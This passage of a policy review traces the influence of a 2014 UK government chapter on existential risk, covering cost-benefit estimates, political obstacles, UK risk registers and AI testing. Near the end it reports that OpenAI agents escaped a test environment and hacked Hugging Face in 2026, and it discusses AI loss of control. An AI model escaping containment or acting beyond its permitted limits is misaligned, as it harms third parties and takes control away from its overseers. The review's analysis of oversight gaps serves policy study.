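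Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. He finds no detailed account of how greater wisdom would reduce the risk so sharply. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but new technology could create dangers faster than the spending removes them. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably reach people on Mars. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would itself end the dangerous period, which is a large omission because some of the people he is answering expect it to.

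*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) argues that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high because they use cumulative risk instead of the risk in a given period, ignore background risk, and neglect how populations change.

These objections weaken the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than other good causes, but they weaken Beckstead and Ord's recommendations much less. One-tenth of the value of a century of human life is still enormous by the standards of government spending. Thorstad also accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the benefit of people alive today, and his models do not count against those measures.

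### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley rely on that kind of benefit to argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter at all.

Beckstead and Ord begin with Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 17%. A constant risk of 1.85% per decade gives the same total.

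Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. With a world population below nine billion, each person would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. That makes the risk to an average American 1.03% per decade, or about 1% after allowing for people who would die of something else first.

They then propose a ten-year programme. Pandemic preparations on the scale of President Biden's 2023 budget request would cost about $176 billion. A national system for detecting new pathogens in waterways and wastewater would cost $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and for AI safety and governance, and a small amount for enforcing the treaty against biological weapons. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

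To estimate the benefit, they assume the programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. This would save an expected 181,500 American lives. To put a money value on saved lives, US agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, or how much extra wage they demand for a small increase. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes the test on their interests alone.

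Ord's estimates affect this result only indirectly, because the benefit calculation uses the 0.1-point reduction in risk rather than the 1.85% total risk. Shulman and Thornley defend that reduction as a low bar but do not measure it. If Ord is right, the programme needs to remove only about a twentieth of the total risk. But if the true risk is a tenth of his estimate and the programme still removes a twentieth of it, the benefit falls to about $65 billion, far below the cost.

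Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point reduction in risk is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit exceeds $8 trillion. The programme would still roughly break even if the risk were twenty times lower. However, this assumes the programme can remove more than a quarter of all the risk, which is a bold claim, especially for AI.

AI accounts for more than half of the 17% risk per century that Shulman and Thornley start from. Without it, the total is about 8%. Ord's figure for AI includes some existential catastrophes that people would survive, but Shulman and Thornley treat every catastrophe it covers as killing at least five billion people.

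Their argument about pandemics is much more secure, because it does not depend on Ord's estimates. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures in their programme would cost. This supports the chapter's recommendations on biology, but not those on AI.

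### How much voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley sympathise with the argument from future generations but reject it as a basis for government policy. If the loss of all future people would be an overwhelming moral disaster, almost any sacrifice by living people could be worthwhile. A government might pay scientists not to develop slightly risky technologies, or keep trained survivors in sealed underground colonies. It might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this, but voters would remove any government that tried.

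They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it already justifies the best measures and further spending achieves less and less. If an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, the total risk is 1%. Halving either probability reduces that risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

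A few measures, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley would fund these only up to the amount citizens are willing to pay to benefit future people. At $5 per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

This argument is a better basis for public policy than the claim about extremely small risks, because voters do not have to accept a disputed view about people who may never exist. However, it supports a measure only if the risk is large enough, and the measure effective enough, to justify the cost.

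### Four political obstacles

If protection is such good value, it may seem strange that governments do not already provide it. Beckstead and Ord give four reasons.

Protection against existential risk is a global public good, so each country receives only part of the benefit of what it spends. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, a $400 billion programme would benefit the United States by $646 billion. At the same value per life, a country with a fifth of the US population, such as the UK, would gain about $130 billion. It would not fund the programme alone, although a group of countries could gain by sharing the cost. For some dangers, a single country that refuses to cooperate could also undo the efforts of the rest.

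Countermeasures are also speculative, which makes agreement difficult. Governments that share the cost of a public good must first agree on how serious the risk is. The policy brief contrasts this with a normal market, where a few well-informed speculators can move the price of an unusual risk even if everyone else ignores it.

The costs of regulation are concentrated on regulators and particular industries, while its benefits are widely spread and mostly invisible. A company knows what a new rule will cost it and has good reason to lobby against it, but hardly anyone campaigns for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that has never happened.

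Finally, many of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot vote. The brief adds that short election cycles give politicians little reason to care about distant benefits.

These obstacles explain how governments could neglect a serious risk, but they do not show that any particular risk is serious, since governments would also spend little on a negligible one. The obstacles also hinder some policies more than others. Horizon scanning avoids most of them because it is cheap and one country can do it without imposing costs on industry. Controls on dangerous research or on AI developers would face all four.

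### When regulators do too little and when they do too much

Beckstead and Ord expect too little regulation, whereas Walport and Craig, in the Government Office for Science's main report, worry about too much. They argue that regulators have a reason to be overcautious, because one who allows something harmful will probably be in serious trouble, while one who blocks something beneficial will probably suffer no consequences. They give the example of new medicines, where rising regulatory demands and fear of lawsuits have made development so expensive that patients with severe but uncommon diseases may go without treatment.

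Both accounts can be right because they describe different situations. Overcaution is likely when a regulator must approve a product before anyone can sell it, and when any harm would appear quickly and be easy to trace. If a new drug injures patients, journalists and courts will ask who approved it, but patients whom a rejected drug would have saved will usually never know that it could have helped them.

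Neglect is more likely when no regulator is clearly responsible for a technology, or when the harm would be unprecedented and fall mostly on other countries or later generations. Officials then have little reason to fear blame, and extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry. Companies also have plenty of reason to resist new rules. Walport and Craig observe that governments get little or no recognition for preventing something bad, which supports Beckstead and Ord's point about invisible benefits.

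A country can be too cautious and too lax within the same field. It might test a new vaccine very strictly but pay little attention to laboratory work that could make a virus more contagious. Walport and Craig propose making regulators accountable for blocking products as well as for approving them. They admit that it is almost impossible to prove what a blocked product would have achieved, but their proposal could still reduce excessive caution about vaccines. It would not affect the laboratory work unless a regulator already had the power to decide whether that work should go ahead.

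## Evidence of the chapter's influence: documents and interviews

By 2026 the British government was assessing the long-term risks of AI and testing the most advanced models, which is close to what Beckstead and Ord had asked for. It might have done so without them. The only direct evidence of influence is a document that cites or responds to the chapter. Later proposals by Beckstead, Ord and their colleagues show that they kept making the case, but not that the chapter helped them. A policy that matches the chapter's advice without citing it is very weak evidence, because officials could have got the idea from other people or from events.

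### Replies and citations

The earliest reply came out on the same day as the chapter, in the Government Office for Science's main report. In it, Walport and Craig caution readers about the "Pandora's box" argument, that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences that threaten the human race. They answer that people opened the box when they discovered fire and learned to work stone and metal. They describe the chapter's subject as a "very narrow class of risk", events that are conceivable in principle but for which there is little evidence. For these, they write, "we must constantly scan the horizon".

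Walport and Craig accept Beckstead and Ord's main request but distrust the kind of argument behind it. Their point about fire is a weak reply, because Beckstead and Ord worry that a few future technologies, unlike past ones such as the stone axe, could end the human species.

They also promise horizon scanning, but give it no budget, deadline or responsible body and leave it out of their formal recommendations. One of those recommendations is that debates should start from specific uses of a technology, which makes the chapter's request harder to carry out. That approach is sensible for a product close to sale, but in 2014 nobody could specify the uses of AI that might prove most dangerous.

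The page on geoengineering may also have influenced Walport and Craig. They argue that decisions need an international dimension when one country's use of a technology creates risks for another, and they give geoengineering as their example. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a similar point about geoengineering, but Walport and Craig do not cite them there, and the example is an obvious one.

In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh list the chapter among notable early steps in policy, next to a report on existential risk that the Finnish government sponsored in 2017. Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-written the geoengineering page, so this is partly an insider's judgement. Their reference also credits the chapter to Walport and Craig, so a reader could take it for the chief adviser's own view. Craig contributed an article on communicating risk to the same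 journal issue, which suggests that she stayed in touch with the field after 2014.

Some documents that might be expected to cite the chapter do not. In January 2021 researchers at CSER, the Cambridge centre that Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had led, sent evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks. Their submission, *Written evidence (RSK0063)* by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, cites 56 works, including several by Ó hÉigeartaigh, but not the chapter. If the chapter had become an important precedent in government, this would have been a good occasion to mention it. None of the fourteen footnotes in the government's own 2025 assessment of AI as a long-term risk refers to it either. These omissions are only weak evidence against influence, because an official can change their mind after reading a paper and never cite it.

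### Later proposals from the same circle

In 2016 Price gave evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into AI. He proposed a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser that would monitor the long-term future of AI and keep technologists, academics and policymakers working together. This would have made the monitoring that Beckstead and Ord wanted permanent. The committee recommended a standing commission on AI, but wanted it to be based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, and to examine social, ethical and legal questions. The government then created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on how to get the most benefit from AI and other uses of data. Price may well have influenced the committee, but his concern with the long term had largely disappeared by the time the government acted.

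Ord made a far more detailed proposal to the Lords inquiry in *Three lines of defence*, which borrows a structure that companies use to manage risk. Eight small units inside government departments would handle particular dangers day to day. A new deputy national security adviser for extreme risks, with an office of 11 including the adviser, would hold the departments to account. An independent institute with a staff of 13 would audit the whole system and recommend improvements.

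The structure would cost £4.12 million a year, and the deputy adviser would have another £4.14 million to pay for the first changes. The total of £8.26 million is about 12 pence for each person in the UK. The AI unit would have three officials and cost £260,000, while the biological unit would have six and cost £514,000. Ord added that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million. The proposal gave much more practical detail than the chapter, which had asked for institutions that were "fit for purpose" without describing any.

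Ord attached a critique of the existing system by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, researchers affiliated with CSER. They found that the National Security Risk Assessment, the confidential document behind the public National Risk Register, excluded low-probability and emerging risks and gave too much weight to recent events. The latest register had estimated that an emerging infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. Hilton and Baylon were campaigning for reform, but if they were right, the official process still left out the chapter's subject six years after Walport and Craig promised constant scanning.

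In June 2021, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther made recommendations to the UK government on biosecurity, AI, risk management and research funding in *Future Proof*. According to his biography in that report, Ord had by then advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. This is good evidence that he had access to government, but it does not show what he advised or whether anyone followed his advice.

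The government moved some way towards his position. While it was preparing a National Resilience Strategy, CSER welcomed its recognition that catastrophic and existential risks are a separate category that needs its own strategic responses, but still wanted a clearer approach to them.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the chapter, because officials also encountered the same ideas elsewhere. The Government Office for Science had published a review of high-impact, low-probability risks in 2011. Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute and co-wrote the policy brief, visited 10 Downing Street on 12 November 2013, a year before the chapter appeared, to advise on existential risk and other topics, according to the institute. Martin Rees, whom Beckstead and Ord cite on engineered pandemics, was a member of the Lords committee that received Ord's proposal (Select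 Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, 2021). Covid-19 had also given people a new reason to think about catastrophes.

### AI in the UK's risk assessments

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, does much of what the chapter recommended on AI. It covers 26 long-term problems, including AI and engineering biology. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed it using workshops and scenarios because they thought ordinary estimates of probability and impact worked badly for such problems.

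The content is much less radical than the chapter. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks, lost jobs and a possible arms race. It also says that someone might use advanced AI to design a biological weapon, which combines the chapter's two main examples. But it does not mention loss of control, in which AI systems escape human oversight, or discuss human extinction. The UK Government also advises organisations using the analysis to steer discussion away from "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", on the grounds that the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. This is reasonable advice for a company planning its staffing, but it would discourage anyone from studying the outcomes that worried Beckstead and Ord.

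In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control over AI. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to this in the reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, but said that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. Jarvis added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. So by 2026 officials were assessing the danger, but in a departmental register instead of the main public one.

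The new National Risk Register, published in July 2026, added seven risks. The additions listed in the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) include interference in elections and other democratic processes, cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure, and large failures of digital systems, but not loss of control.

The way the government builds the register helps to explain this. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes each entry as a reasonable worst case, which leaves out "highly unlikely extremes". Officials estimate the chance of an accident over the next five years. Ord's figure of 10% per century for AI is about 0.5% over five years if the risk is constant. That would fall in the second-lowest of the register's five likelihood bands. The lowest band covers anything below 0.2%, so even a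 much smaller estimate would fit on the scale. The obstacle is the decision to plan only for plausible versions of each emergency.

The guide also separates sudden emergencies from chronic problems that do damage over many years, and puts AI among the chronic ones. Three months later, officials warned in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are used to. That danger fits the sudden category, which is a good argument for adding it to the register of emergencies.

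### Expert review and government testing

The policy brief proposed an independent review modelled on the Stern Review, and AI now has a rough counterpart in the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. Experts from institutions around the world contributed to it, as Milburn (2026) notes in *Navigating the challenges of AI*. The report presents loss of control to governments as one of the risks to assess. According to ASIS International, the experts call this risk hypothetical but warn that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible.

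Government testing of AI models has gone further than anything in the chapter. In 2023, the UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute to examine advanced models. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (more than a fivefold increase each year), and that the newest models had exceeded this trend.

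An incident in July 2026 showed how difficult it is to build the safe testing environments that the policy brief had proposed. Several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The chair of the House of Commons science committee described the incident in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

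In October the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models. It also planned to consider loss of control when strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, and to look at how companies could report near misses. The following month another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found large gaps in the law. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models, so the institute's testing depends on the cooperation of the companies it tests. The other gaps include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous work and protection for whistleblowers. The last of these resembles the policy brief's idea of anonymous reporting.

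On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*. This resembles the "intelligence explosion" that the AAAI panel had doubted. But by then ministers had recent incidents and test results to worry about, which Narayan gave as the reasons for the government's actions in September. These explain the government's urgency better than a chapter from 2014 does.

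### DNA screening and a law in the United States

In his evidence to the Lords, Ord still proposed that an official push for the DNA screening described in the policy brief, at a cost of about £79,000 a year. In October 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published voluntary screening guidance for the industry. Voluntary guidance leaves much of the danger in place, because careful companies bear the cost of screening while malicious customers can go to less careful ones.

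Spending on biological security in general has grown much more. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office reported around £1 billion for health protection measures under a new pandemic strategy, and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Both are part of the UK's 2023 Biological Security Strategy. Covid-19 is the obvious explanation for much of this growth, and most of the measures would be worthwhile even if nobody engineered a pathogen.

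The United States has adopted Beckstead and Ord's central recommendation more directly. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence legislation. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to assess global catastrophic and existential risks, including those from emerging technologies, every ten years. They must also plan how to protect civilians. The Act is poor evidence of the British chapter's influence, but it does show that a legislature can order officials to study human extinction despite the political obstacles that Beckstead and Ord describe.

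### What policymakers said about the obstacles

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people whose work covered the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. Nathan and Hyams asked open questions about technological dangers over the next 50 to 100 years and about obstacles to good governance, then looked for themes in the transcripts.

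Nathan and Hyams began with trusted contacts, who led them to others. This gave them access to very senior people but may have favoured those who already took the subject seriously. They do not claim that their 16 interviews represent policymakers in general. They also do not cite the chapter, so their study tests its political argument but not its influence.

Most of those interviewed thought existing arrangements were inadequate, and several expected improvement only after a disaster. In late 2019, a government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after something had happened, as the United States had done with terrorism. Covid-19 soon proved the adviser right. The British response to the AI incidents of 2026 fits the same pattern and also supports the chapter's warning about learning by trial and error.

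The interviews provide more support for some of the chapter's four obstacles than for others. On global public goods, an expert on health security pointed out that a government producing something scarce in a crisis must serve its own citizens first, whatever it has agreed with other countries. Others described economic and military competition between states. The head of a non-governmental organisation added that strict rules in one country might drive companies to another.

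The interviews also offer plenty of support for the claim that politics is short-sighted. An epidemiologist explained that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because they protect the whole population all the time, and politicians treat each emergency as a freak event. This fits the chapter's point that the benefits of prevention are widely spread and hard to see. However, the people Nathan and Hyams quote blame news cycles, budgets and rivalry between agencies. They do not mention that future generations cannot vote, which Beckstead and Ord emphasise. The interviews also provide little evidence that industries lobby against safety rules.

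Nathan and Hyams found one obstacle that the chapter leaves out. Officials neglect some risks almost by accident, because they are overworked and the subject isn't part of anyone's job. One person compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. This kind of neglect is easier to fix than competition between great powers. Another person described persuading a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which released significant funding for research on the ethics of one such risk. By this person's account, the member of Congress the aide worked for neither understood the issue nor cared about it.

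Interviewees disagreed about whether the language of catastrophe helps. One thought it scared senior leaders and preferred to talk about "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that within a few years he could tell a general he worked on existential risk without being taken for a "doomsday prepper". A leading AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms, and Walport and Craig had similarly wanted to discuss specific uses. The British government has mostly chosen cautious language, and its recent documents refer to chronic risks, resilience and loss of control.
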